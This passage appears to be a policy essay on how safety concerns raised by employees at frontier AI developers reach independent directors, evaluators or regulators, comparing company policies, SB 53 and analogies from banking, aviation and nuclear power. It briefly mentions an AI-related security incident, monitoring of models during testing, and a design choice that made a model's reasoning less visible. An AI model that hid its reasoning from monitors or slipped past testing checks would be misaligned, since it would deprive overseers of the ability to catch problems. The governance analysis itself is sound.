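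Korbak says that his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. He isn't a neutral witness, but the terms OpenAI has since set for outside assessors won't reassure neutral observers either. Apollo Research, one of four groups OpenAI appointed in November, must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. An employee who isn't on the approved list therefore can't tell an assessor about a decision by the chief executive without the company finding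 out.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

A safety report can also fail to bring about change without anyone losing a job. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say that no new precautions followed. The New York Times saw the messages, and *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the start of its report.

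These employees' warnings arrived in time and reached people who could have stopped the tests the same day, but those people were also responsible for the release date. The House Democrats noted that OpenAI didn't mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August.

Better monitoring might have helped. Constantin reports that OpenAI replayed the incident with its new monitoring system, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI ran the test itself and knew what to look for, so the result probably overstates how well the system works. Still, it suggests that the two employees had asked for something useful. More evidence may emerge in court, because California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

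### Cases at the other developers

Most of the known cases come from OpenAI. OpenAI may treat dissent worse than its competitors do, but it has also faced a trial, several congressional inquiries and far more press attention, which may have revealed more cases.

Anthropic had a milder version of the exit-agreement problem. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. He said the company was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning that some AI researchers thought their products might wipe out humanity. Amodei and Altman both endorsed slowing frontier research soon afterwards. Coxon's warning may have influenced them, but through public pressure rather than a reporting channel.

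At Google DeepMind, nearly 200 employees signed an internal letter in 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts and create a body to prevent future military use of its technology. Time magazine reported that August that the signatories had received no meaningful response. In 2018, Google had responded to an earlier protest by deciding not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Thousands of its employees had objected to the contract, and about a dozen had resigned.

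Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at Meta's messaging service WhatsApp, says he reported serious security weaknesses to senior executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, before the company dismissed him in February 2025. He sued that September. Meta says he performed poorly and that the Labor Department had dismissed his initial complaint. The case isn't about frontier AI, but it is one of the few in which an employee says he wrote to a founder who controls the board, which left no one higher in the company to appeal to.

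The xAI engineer Benjamin De Kraker left the same month. He said xAI told him to delete a post that ranked its forthcoming model below some competitors' models, or lose his job. The post expressed a public opinion and didn't report a danger, but a colleague with a safety concern might still have concluded that speaking up could put their job at risk.

Project Maven is the clearest case here of employees changing a decision, and it took thousands of signatures and heavy press coverage. A confidential report that stopped a dangerous release would be much harder to find, because the company would have little reason to announce it and the employee would probably prefer to stay anonymous. The public cases are therefore a biased sample, in which failed complaints are bound to outnumber successful ones.

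### What research on hotlines shows

Better evidence comes from companies outside AI. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million reports from employees of American listed companies. The records came from Navex, which also runs Anthropic's hotline. After adjusting for differences such as company size, the researchers found that companies whose employees used the reporting system more heavily, by one standard deviation, later had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over three years.

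The study can't show that the hotlines prevented lawsuits, because a well-run company might both encourage reports and stay out of court. It also measures ordinary misconduct rather than rare catastrophes. But it gives reason to doubt that a company with many internal reports must have many problems, and executives who boast about a silent hotline may be mistaking a bad sign for a good one.

Navex's benchmark figures offer a rough way to judge whether a developer is receiving unusually few reports. In recent years Navex's typical customer has received about 1.5 reports per 100 employees annually, which would be about 45 a year for a developer with 3,000 staff. Many of those reports concern workplace behaviour, so a developer should expect far fewer from a channel that accepts only reports of safety policy breaches.

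Figures on retaliation are easy to misread, including those that AIWI quotes from the securities regulator. The figure of 75% for successful whistleblowers who first reported internally appears to come from the regulator's annual report for 2021. It covers only award recipients who had worked for the company concerned, and it includes some who hadn't reported internally but understood that their managers already knew. It therefore overstates, at least slightly, how many had used an internal channel.

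The 95% figure for retaliation cases is harder to assess because AIWI gives neither the years nor the number of cases. Whistleblower advocates have cited similar figures for years. In 2010, the National Whistleblower Center found that about 90% of employees who sued over fraud against the government had first reported it internally. That figure covers only people who eventually sued, so it doesn't measure retaliation either.

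Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing, 950 internally and 50 only to a regulator. If employers punish 95 of the first group and 5 of the second, internal reporters make up 95% of the retaliation cases, but everyone's risk was 10%. If employers punish 760 and 40, internal reporters still make up 95% of the cases, but the risk is 80%. The 95% mostly reflects how many people report internally. To measure the risk, a researcher has to find out what share of everyone who reported was punished for it.

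The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, surveys workers about retaliation. In 2020, 79% of American employees who had reported misconduct said they then experienced retaliation, compared with 44% in 2017. Employers are unlikely to have become that much more vindictive in three years, so the survey's methods or the unusual conditions of 2020 probably explain part of the increase. The figures also depend on what employees regard as retaliation, which can range from being snubbed to being dismissed. Even 44% is high enough to take seriously, but both figures are weak evidence of how employers would treat a safety researcher whose skills several rival companies want.

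### How to tell a failing channel from a quiet one

Repeated leaks of the same complaint are probably the best sign that an internal reporting channel is failing. Bitterness is a much less likely explanation when several people independently describe the same problem, and messages they sent at the time support them, than when one former employee tells a newspaper that managers ignored her. OpenAI's critics have this kind of evidence about monitoring and security.

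Departures are weaker evidence. In August 2024 a former researcher said that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Some may have left for more money or a different research project. Departures are stronger evidence when people who leave at different times give the same specific reason. Silence suggests that former staff had no complaints only if they are free to speak, so an outsider should first find out what the company asks departing staff to sign.

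An outsider can also look at how a company dismisses someone who recently raised a concern. It is a bad sign if the employee gets no written reason, or if the reason changes between the meeting and the press statement. It is a better sign if someone outside the chain of command reviewed the decision before it took effect. A company can confirm that the review happened without publishing anything about the employee.

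A working channel should sometimes change the company's decisions. Each year, a developer could report, without identifying anyone, how many safety concerns it received, how many reached a director, and how many led it to repeat a test or delay a release. Small numbers would be credible at a company with a few thousand staff. If the company reported several dozen concerns over three years and none had changed a decision, employees would have good reason to take their next concern elsewhere.

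## Escalation options that do not depend on the chief executive

Before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees sent their warnings about monitoring to executives who were responsible for the release date. A developer can prevent this conflict of interest by changing who else sees a report, who employs the people who check it, or who can act on it. More distant recipients are harder for the chief executive to influence, but they usually know less about the company and take longer to act.

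### Copying a director on every report

The simplest change is to set the reporting software to send the full text of each safety report to a non-executive director at the same time as the case manager. Management still investigates, but the director can read what the employee wrote before anyone has summarised it, and can phone the head of the testing team the same afternoon.

The full report then arrives in time, and someone outside management is among the first to receive it. This does not change who appointed the director or what she can stop. It would take some of her time, though probably not much. At the rate typical of Navex's customers, she would see a few dozen complaints a year, and only some would be about the safety of the company's models.

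Since 2016 the UK's financial regulator has required large banks to make a non-executive director responsible for the independence of their whistleblowing systems, although this "whistleblowers' champion" doesn't have to read individual reports. In June 2016, members of Barclays' board received an anonymous letter about a recently hired senior executive, which also criticised chief executive Jes Staley's role in the hiring. Staley saw the letter and later had the bank's security team try to identify the author. The team failed, and in 2018 regulators fined Staley £642,430, but he kept his job.

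The Barclays letter reached directors straight away, but the man it criticised still received it. A rule that reports go directly to a director therefore needs a second rule that forbids the director from passing a report to anyone whose conduct or decision it questions.

The rule would apply only to formal reports, and the director has no duty to respond to most of them. These limits should help address two objections managers may raise, that a director who reads every complaint will start doing their job and that staff will exaggerate to get her attention. OpenAI could still encourage people to raise ordinary disagreements in launch reviews.

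### Rerouting reports about an executive

Reporting software can also keep a report away from the people it concerns. The person reporting lists who was involved, and if the list includes an executive, the system blocks that executive and their subordinates from the file and sends the case to a director. This goes further than SB 53, which doesn't change who investigates. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy doesn't set out a separate process for misconduct by senior leaders.

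The weakness, as under SB 53, is that employees often don't know who approved what. A better trigger would be what the report is about. The company could treat any complaint about a release as a complaint about the people who approve releases, who at Anthropic are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. An engineer who finds that her colleagues tested the wrong version of a model could then describe the test without accusing anyone.

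The US government does something similar for its inspectors general, the officials who investigate wrongdoing in federal agencies. Allegations against an inspector general go to a separate committee, made up mostly of other inspectors general. The committee investigated Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general for homeland security, for more than three years and found misconduct in 2024. But it could only make recommendations, and he stayed in his post. Sending a report to a different person first does not by itself give that person a deadline or any power to act.

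Some employees might name the chief executive just to jump the queue. That would be a nuisance, but a director can send a misdirected report back to the compliance team in a few minutes.

### A board committee with its own staff

A director who receives an alarming report needs a way to check it without relying on people who work for the chief executive. A board safety committee can do this if it has its own lawyers, a budget it can spend without management's approval, and two or three engineers who can open the test records themselves.

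The lawyers matter partly because the company's own lawyers may have to defend it against the employee. AIWI notes that OpenAI gives no assurance that it won't invoke attorney-client privilege over its discussions of a report. Invoking it could weaken the employee's case if she later sued over retaliation. The engineers matter because many safety complaints depend on a fact in a log, such as which version of a model somebody tested on a particular day.

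OpenAI's directors could have used such a staff in 2023 to check the claims in Sutskever's memo. An inquiry might have leaked, but it might also have given the directors an example to offer employees who wanted to know why Altman had been removed.

Staff like these would cost several million dollars a year at AI engineers' salaries, which is little for a company with Anthropic's revenue. The more serious objection is that directors might start running a rival safety department. A job description that limits the committee's staff to checking disputed facts and leaves the design of tests to others would help prevent this.

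Boeing's experience with a board safety committee is discouraging. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, the company's board created a permanent aerospace safety committee in August 2019. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. The following month, an expert group that the US aviation regulator had convened before the accident reported that Boeing employees found the company's several reporting systems confusing and that some doubted they could raise concerns without retaliation. The committee, by then more than four years old, may have improved other things, but it could not act on any concerns that employees were too confused or afraid to report.

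A committee can stop a release only if its charter gives it that power, as OpenAI's does. Having its own lawyers and engineers won't make the committee independent if the chief executive influences who sits on it.

### A safety officer whom only the committee can dismiss

Directors meet a few times a year, whereas a safety officer works at the company every day. In this design, the officer attends launch meetings and works with the chief executive, but only the board's safety committee can appoint her, dismiss her or set her pay.

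Some banking rules give chief risk officers a way to reach the board without going through the chief executive. The US Federal Reserve requires the chief risk officer of a large bank to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. European Union rules prevent a bank from removing its head of risk without approval from the board in its supervisory role. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, says a bank should also announce such a removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its regulator.

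Some evidence suggests that the reporting line matters. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns during the 2007–2008 crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. However, relatively few banks had the officer report to the board, and those that did might already have been more cautious. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. Banks with higher scores before the crisis made fewer bad loans and had less exposure to extreme losses. Existing caution might explain this result too, although the study tried several ways to account for it.

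The brokerage MF Global shows the limits of access to the board. In 2010 its chief risk officer, Michael Roseman, warned the directors about the firm's growing bets on European government bonds, which he could not stop himself. The directors sided with Jon Corzine, the chief executive, and allowed him to increase the bets. Roseman left early in 2011, and the firm collapsed that October.

At an AI developer, the officer could have more power than Roseman did. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already has to approve deployment decisions, so changing who can dismiss him would make his existing veto much harder to override. The change would require almost nothing of Anthropic, though it might matter less while a co-founder holds the post.

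A chief executive can fairly object to having a senior colleague he can't dismiss, particularly one who turns out to be incompetent, though he could still ask the committee to replace her and explain why. But he could make her ineffective by cutting her team or leaving her out of meetings, so the committee would need to approve her budget and hear from her without him present.

### Internal audit

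Most of these options depend on somebody making a complaint, but internal auditors also look for problems themselves. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes internal audit as a team inside the company that is independent of senior management, reports directly to the board, and assesses whether the company's risk controls work. The auditors check the work of the people who test models rather than testing the models themselves. They can also receive complaints.

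Schuett bases the proposal on the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The first line makes the product and is responsible for its risks. At a developer, this would be the research and product teams. The second line consists of specialists who advise and challenge the first, and would be a body like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in the company's core operations. An auditor might pick five recent releases and check whether the model version in each safety test matches the version customers received. She could catch the wrong-version problem without any employee having to take a risk.

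The head of internal audit has two advantages over a compliance officer as a contact point for whistleblowers. She already reports to directors, and she has a reason to ask for files at any time, so a request prompted by a complaint doesn't reveal that anyone complained.

The best-known internal auditor to go over an executive's head is Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit at the telecommunications company WorldCom. In June 2002 she was investigating ordinary expenses that accountants had recorded as investments when Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead. About two weeks later the directors dismissed Sullivan, and the company announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion.

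Cooper could point to accounting rules, and anyone who knew them could see that the entries were wrong. An auditor of AI safety will often have to decide whether a test was good enough without an agreed standard. Schuett concedes that the benefits of internal audit depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice. He also warns that it adds friction and that senior management can capture it. The research he cites associates internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but it comes from ordinary companies and mostly concerns their finances.

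*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses what the auditors should cover beyond individual models, how much technical information they need, whether to employ them or hire an outside firm, and how often they should report. An outside firm is easier to keep independent, but employing the auditors makes it easier to protect secrets. For safety complaints, the main limitation is how often audits happen. An annual audit might find that a company routinely tests the wrong version, but it would probably miss the engineer's nine days unless she went to the auditors herself. Even then, they would need a rule allowing them to tell the committee immediately. Auditors can't order a delay, because their independence depends on staying out of the company's decisions.

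### Ombudsmen and employee concerns programmes

An ombudsman is a neutral person whom employees can consult in confidence. Ombudsmen keep few records and don't usually investigate formally. If an engineer isn't sure whether a skipped test is a breach or a misunderstanding, the ombudsman can explain her options and, with her permission, raise the matter without naming her. The service costs one or two salaries.

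An ombudsman has no power over a release, and an ombudsman's promise of confidentiality may not survive a lawsuit. In *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas* (1997), a former employee of the aircraft maker sought documents from the company's ombudsman, and a federal appeals court held that the law gave conversations with an ombudsman no special protection. A developer should warn employees of this before they talk to its ombudsman. An ombudsman is useful for a first conversation, but if the company treats that conversation as a report, a serious concern could go no further than the ombudsman.

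American nuclear plants have a stronger version called an employee concerns programme. Its staff investigate complaints from workers who don't want to go to their own supervisors, and report to a senior executive outside the ordinary chain of command. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) encourages plants to have one but doesn't generally require it.

In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, objected that the plant was moving all the fuel out of a reactor at once, faster than its licence allowed. The owner resisted for years, and Galatis eventually took his case to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and then to *Time* magazine. In October 1996 the NRC ordered the owner to fix the way it handled employees' concerns and to pay an outside firm, which the NRC had to approve, to monitor its progress. By then all three reactors had shut down, and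 the NRC wouldn't let them restart until it was satisfied. The first restarted in the summer of 1998, and the NRC lifted the order in March 1999.

The owner had a strong reason to listen to its staff, since it spent heavily on replacement electricity during every month of delay. Employee concerns programmes seem less reliable without that pressure. In 2016 the NRC told the Tennessee Valley Authority that operators at its Watts Bar plant were reluctant to raise concerns, although the plant had such a programme. An AI developer could copy the programme quite cheaply, but it couldn't create a regulator that keeps its product off the market until employees trust the programme.

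### The trust or the Foundation as a recipient

A report could also go to the body that appoints the directors. At Anthropic, this would mean copying safety reports about senior people to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and giving the trustees a contractual right, which they now lack, to see the underlying documents.

The trustees are more independent recipients of reports than any executive, because Dario Amodei can neither choose nor remove them. The trust's power suits slow problems better than urgent ones. Trustees can't halt an ordinary release, but they can replace four directors, and they would have good reason to if those directors ignored a series of reports. Trustees can't learn that reports are being ignored if they receive only a summary from the people ignoring them.

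A controlling foundation sometimes acts against a board. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, disagreed with the company's directors about how far and how fast to change the board. The chair and six other independent directors left, and the Foundation's chair became the company's chair the following month. That dispute was about commercial performance, which the Foundation could follow from published results, whereas Anthropic's trustees would need somebody to tell them about a safety failure.

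If a report goes to a director, a trustee and an executive, each may assume that one of the others is dealing with it. Trustees with other careers are also unlikely to read test logs. Using the trust only for appeals reduces both problems. An employee would go to the trust if the director who received her report hadn't replied within, say, five days, or had dismissed her concern without giving a reason.

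OpenAI would gain less, because its two boards overlap so much that a report to the whole Foundation board could reach the person it was about. Sending the report only to the Foundation directors who don't also sit on OpenAI Group's board would make more sense. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is the obvious choice.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. An employee could then raise a concern with someone on site who doesn't report to the chief executive. The two companies have since differed considerably in what they have delivered.

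In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-level access. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, the team's six members have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can dispute those publicly.

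This is a real improvement on the earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an agreement that let Anthropic block publication altogether, although Anthropic redacted nothing. They based the review only on the internal version of the report.

Evaluators with greater access have had more of their evidence redacted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redaction is unavoidable, since evaluators who have seen more secrets have more to leave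 out. But an employee who hopes METR will make her evidence public may find that only the conclusion is published.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. So the engineer could probably tell someone at METR about the wrong version without going through management. But METR can't delay the release, and its job is to assess risk, not to handle complaints. Her legal position is also uncertain, because SB 53 probably doesn't cover disclosures to an outside evaluator.

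Anthropic could fix much of this by naming METR as a recipient in its reporting policy and letting METR take a concern directly to a director whom the trust elected. It could also guarantee private interviews with staff, which METR proposed the day before Anthropic's announcement. The ban on discussing architecture is harder to relax because it protects valuable secrets. But it also covers the kind of design choice that made the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra less visible, so an employee worried about such a choice couldn't explain the concern fully to METR.

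An employee worried about a biological test has a weaker option, because SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of the August Risk Report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio has the lowest of the three levels of access that Anthropic is creating, and METR has the highest. CNA reports that Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights after the review.

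OpenAI signed agreements with four groups in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements as pilots. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will spend four months at the company, and calls the right to publicly explain the limits on their work an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI had to approve, were due to start six weeks of work in early December. They may ask OpenAI for more access, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

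OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. An outside evaluator working inside OpenAI can therefore bypass Altman and reach the directors who can halt a release. This is better than any term METR is known to have at Anthropic. The agreement would need one more sentence to cover concerns that employees bring to the evaluators.

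For now, employees will have few chances to bring concerns to the assessors. Mowshowitz points out that the assessors cannot access Slack, where much of the company's discussion takes place, and that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff some evaluators speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Transluce and Apollo's published terms largely support the criticism.

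Evaluators also need time. Mother Jones reports that the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A team with that much work would struggle to also investigate an unexpected complaint.

It also matters who chose the evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet the first evaluator it named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing against such ties. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for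 its pilot, but OpenAI could still decline to invite it back.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the way bank regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Those examiners have government power behind them, but even they can become too accommodating. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed at Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about how the bank handled conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied it and a court dismissed her lawsuit, but she had secretly recorded meetings in which some of her colleagues sounded very deferential to the bank. An evaluator that an AI developer can dismiss has more reason to be accommodating than the New York Fed did.

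### Confidential advice from outside

An employee may not know whether what she has seen is serious, and asking around at work could expose her. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for this situation. She can anonymously ask independent experts questions through a secure platform, without revealing confidential information. For example, she might ask whether test results from an earlier version of a model are good evidence about a version that has had more training.

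Nobody at Third Opinion can delay a release, and the experts don't see the company's files. The service helps an employee decide whether to file a report and how to word it, which should also spare the company some mistaken reports at no cost.

Using such a service risks leaks. Even a deliberately general question can reveal something to an expert who follows the industry closely, and an employer may not accept that the employee left the secrets out. Mikita Balesni says he left them out of his proposal, and OpenAI dismissed him anyway. Developers could remove much of this fear by stating in their policies that staff may use the service and listing the subjects they must not mention.

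Aviation has a much larger confidential reporting system, which was set up after a crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about the same approach and narrowly escaped. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's pilots.

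The aviation regulator set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports. Its analysts remove details that could identify the reporter and issue warnings about hazards. The regulator waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who wrote one.

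NASA passes warnings from one airline to the rest, though it can't ground an aircraft, and because pilots decide what to report, the number of reports doesn't show how common a hazard is. None of the channels at AI developers can pass a warning between companies. If engineers at three companies independently reported that schedules left no time for the same test, a neutral body could say so without naming anyone. Keeping the engineers anonymous would be harder than in aviation, since perhaps a few dozen people in the world run some of these tests.

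### Regulators

Among outside recipients of safety reports, only a regulator could stop a release without the company's consent. The most complete example of such a system is in the U.S. nuclear industry, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating plant and can shut a reactor down. Workers can speak to the inspectors privately, and federal law forbids retaliation.

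Reporting to a regulator is still slow and fallible. Galatis waited more than three years for action, and the NRC's inspector general found that NRC staff had long known how Millstone was handling its fuel. A regulator with a small staff and many companies to watch will miss things that are obvious to the companies' employees.

The European Union comes closest to having such a regulator for AI. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel where people can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act and answer follow-up questions. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, fine them, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. These powers are too new to show how quickly it would respond to a report about a release planned for the following week, and it couldn't stop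 a release in the United States.

American employees have fewer options. Sayidali and colleagues argue that someone who had warned the federal government about the danger that led to the Hugging Face attack might have had no protection, because the danger may not have broken any law. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would give employees and contractors protections like those in Grassley's bill. Either measure would make it safer for an employee to warn the government, but neither would give officials the power to act on the warning.

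Companies can reasonably fear that a regulator would leak secrets or overreact to a report it didn't understand. The EU's rules on professional secrecy help prevent leaks. To avoid overreacting, a regulator could first ask for the test records and a written answer within a few days, and only then consider anything stronger.

### False reports, leaks, ignorance and delay

Some reports will be wrong, and a few will be dishonest. An employee who expects to lose her job might file a false report for protection, or a researcher might file one to delay a rival team's project. According to Navex's benchmarks, companies in recent years have substantiated a little over 40% of the reports they investigated, and have substantiated anonymous reports less often than signed ones. The rest include honest mistakes and true complaints that nobody could prove, so the share of malicious reports must be much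 lower than 60%, though nobody knows how much lower. A false report that only goes to a director wastes about an hour of the director's time. It does more harm if it automatically halts a release, which is a good reason to require a human decision first.

Leaks worry the companies most. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, another Reuters report, says that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators might take secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The bar on working at two developers seems sensible, but having employees watch would make it almost impossible for anyone to tell an evaluator something in confidence.

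The risk of leaks is lowest when a complaint goes to a director, who owes the company a legal duty of confidentiality and may already receive more sensitive information than a typical complaint contains. The reporting system can also keep the text on a company server and show it only on a secure device. If a company still considers its own directors a security risk, a reporting policy will not solve that problem.

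Directors often lack technical knowledge, and some complaints will be beyond them, but many are simpler than they look. A retired judge can insist on knowing whether the company tested the right version, because that is a factual question. The committee would have to hire experts to judge whether a test was difficult enough to reveal a dangerous capability. American banking rules offer a compromise, since they require the risk committee of a large bank to include at least one person with experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial firm but allow the other members to be generalists.

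The objection with the most money at stake is that a hold delays release. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $90 million a day. If a new model would add a tenth to that, a ten-day hold would cost $9 million a day, or $90 million in total, while existing models kept selling. Four such holds in a year, all mistaken, would cost $360 million, or about 1% of annual revenue at that rate. Losing customers to a competitor who released first could cost more. But a company that tests the right version in the first place would rarely face such a hold.

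### The smallest combination that works

A developer doesn't need all of these arrangements. Four changes, taken together, would answer the four questions.

1. The full text of every formal safety report goes to a named director outside management at the same moment as it goes to the company's investigators. Nobody who approved the decision in question can open the file.
2. That director owes her seat to a body that the chief executive doesn't control, and only that body can remove her.
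3. She can order a release to wait for up to ten days. Only the board's safety committee can extend the delay.
4. The committee employs at least one engineer with full access to test records, whom management can't dismiss.

The first change covers who receives the report and when. It comes before the others because independence and authority don't help a director who hears about the problem only after the release. The second change matters most when the report is about the chief executive, because a director who expects him to decide whether she gets another term may persuade herself that the matter can wait.

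The temporary hold is the most contentious part. It delays the release while people find out what happened. Without it, the director would have to persuade a majority of the board before the release date, and the chief executive could get the release through by being hard to reach. Ten days is long enough to rerun many tests and short enough that one director's mistake wouldn't do lasting harm. The director would also have to explain her decision to the committee, which should discourage her from using the power lightly.

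The four questions don't strictly require the engineer, but a director without one would have to choose between trusting an anonymous report and the managers it criticises. One engineer could settle the simpler disputes in a day. A safety officer whom only the committee can dismiss would do this job better, and a company that already has a suitable officer should give her this protection instead of hiring someone else.

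Internal audit and embedded evaluators would both strengthen the system, particularly by finding problems that nobody reports. They aren't in the minimum because neither can stop a release and both take longer to set up. An ombudsman or Third Opinion would help employees decide whether to report.

OpenAI needs the fewest changes. Its safety committee can already halt a release, and Kolter has a right to information, so the main gap is that Compliance decides which concerns he sees. Altman should also have no vote in choosing the committee's members or chair. Anthropic would have to send the reports to one of its trust-elected directors and give that director the power to order a hold. Alphabet's directors owe their seats to founders who don't run the company day to day, so the same design could work for a complaint about Sundar Pichai or Demis Hassabis, though probably not for one about Sergey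 Brin.

The second change is impossible at Meta and SpaceX while Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk control the votes. Either company could adopt the other three, but a report about either man would still go to a director he could remove. Employees there need a recipient outside the company with the legal power to stop a release, and the United States has no such recipient.

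## One safety concern followed through four routes

In this invented case, an engineer works on safeguards against biological misuse. On Monday 5 April 2027 she reads the launch plan for a new model, which her company will release on Thursday 15 April. The company's safety policy requires a classifier that screens conversations for requests about biological weapons. The plan provides one for the public app, but a large business customer will reach the model through a separate connection that has none. The chief executive has approved the plan. Her manager tells her the decision is final, so she files a report that afternoon and names the chief executive in it.

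Her report could take any of four routes: Anthropic's published policy, OpenAI's published policy, a channel that does only what California's SB 53 requires, or the minimum combination of four changes set out in the previous section. The counts below include anyone who could, without breaking the written rules, keep the report from every non-executive director until after the release.

### Who can hold the report back

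On the route Anthropic published in December 2025, two people, the case manager and the Responsible Scaling Officer, could hold the concern back. Both presumably answer to the chief executive, directly or through a superior, and the officer would be judging a release that he had approved.

The officer could reject the engineer's complaint in good faith. In its current policy, Anthropic commits either to keep its practices in line with the safeguards it has described or to track and report noteworthy departures, generally in a later Risk Report. The officer could treat the missing classifier as such a departure and disclose it months after the release. The engineer could fairly reply that Anthropic also says it will keep its protections against biological misuse at least as robust as they are now, but the officer makes the judgement calls on what the policy means.

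She could improve her chances by writing that her report concerns both people who approved the release. At least one recipient would then have to be a board member, though that member could still be the company's President.

At OpenAI, up to three people could hold back a safety concern. A member of the Compliance team and a subject-matter expert can close it together, or they can pass it to a senior leader who takes no action. All three presumably answer to the chief executive, unless the senior leader is the chief executive.

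The engineer might do better to report misconduct. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) requires intent only for breaches of the company's own AI safety policies, so a breach of the law on safe AI development counts as misconduct even if unintentional. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish under it. If that framework also requires the classifier, she wouldn't have to prove that the chief executive intended a breach. OpenAI would check for conflicts of interest before assigning the case and would normally update her by 5 May, but it still wouldn't have to tell a director.

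SB 53 doesn't specify who opens reports. At a company that did only what the Act requires, it would probably be a head of compliance who answers to the chief executive. The head of compliance couldn't withhold the report indefinitely, because the company must share it at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except the chief executive she has accused, but he could wait until after the release to share it.

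According to the text that AGORA reproduces, the Act also requires a large developer to publish a summary of the steps it took to fulfil its framework no later than the day it releases a new model. If the summary implied that the classifier was in place everywhere, it could be a materially false statement. The Act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but the company would find that defence harder to use with the engineer's report in its files. A careful head of compliance would therefore want to settle the matter before 15 April, although he might try to do so with the chief executive.

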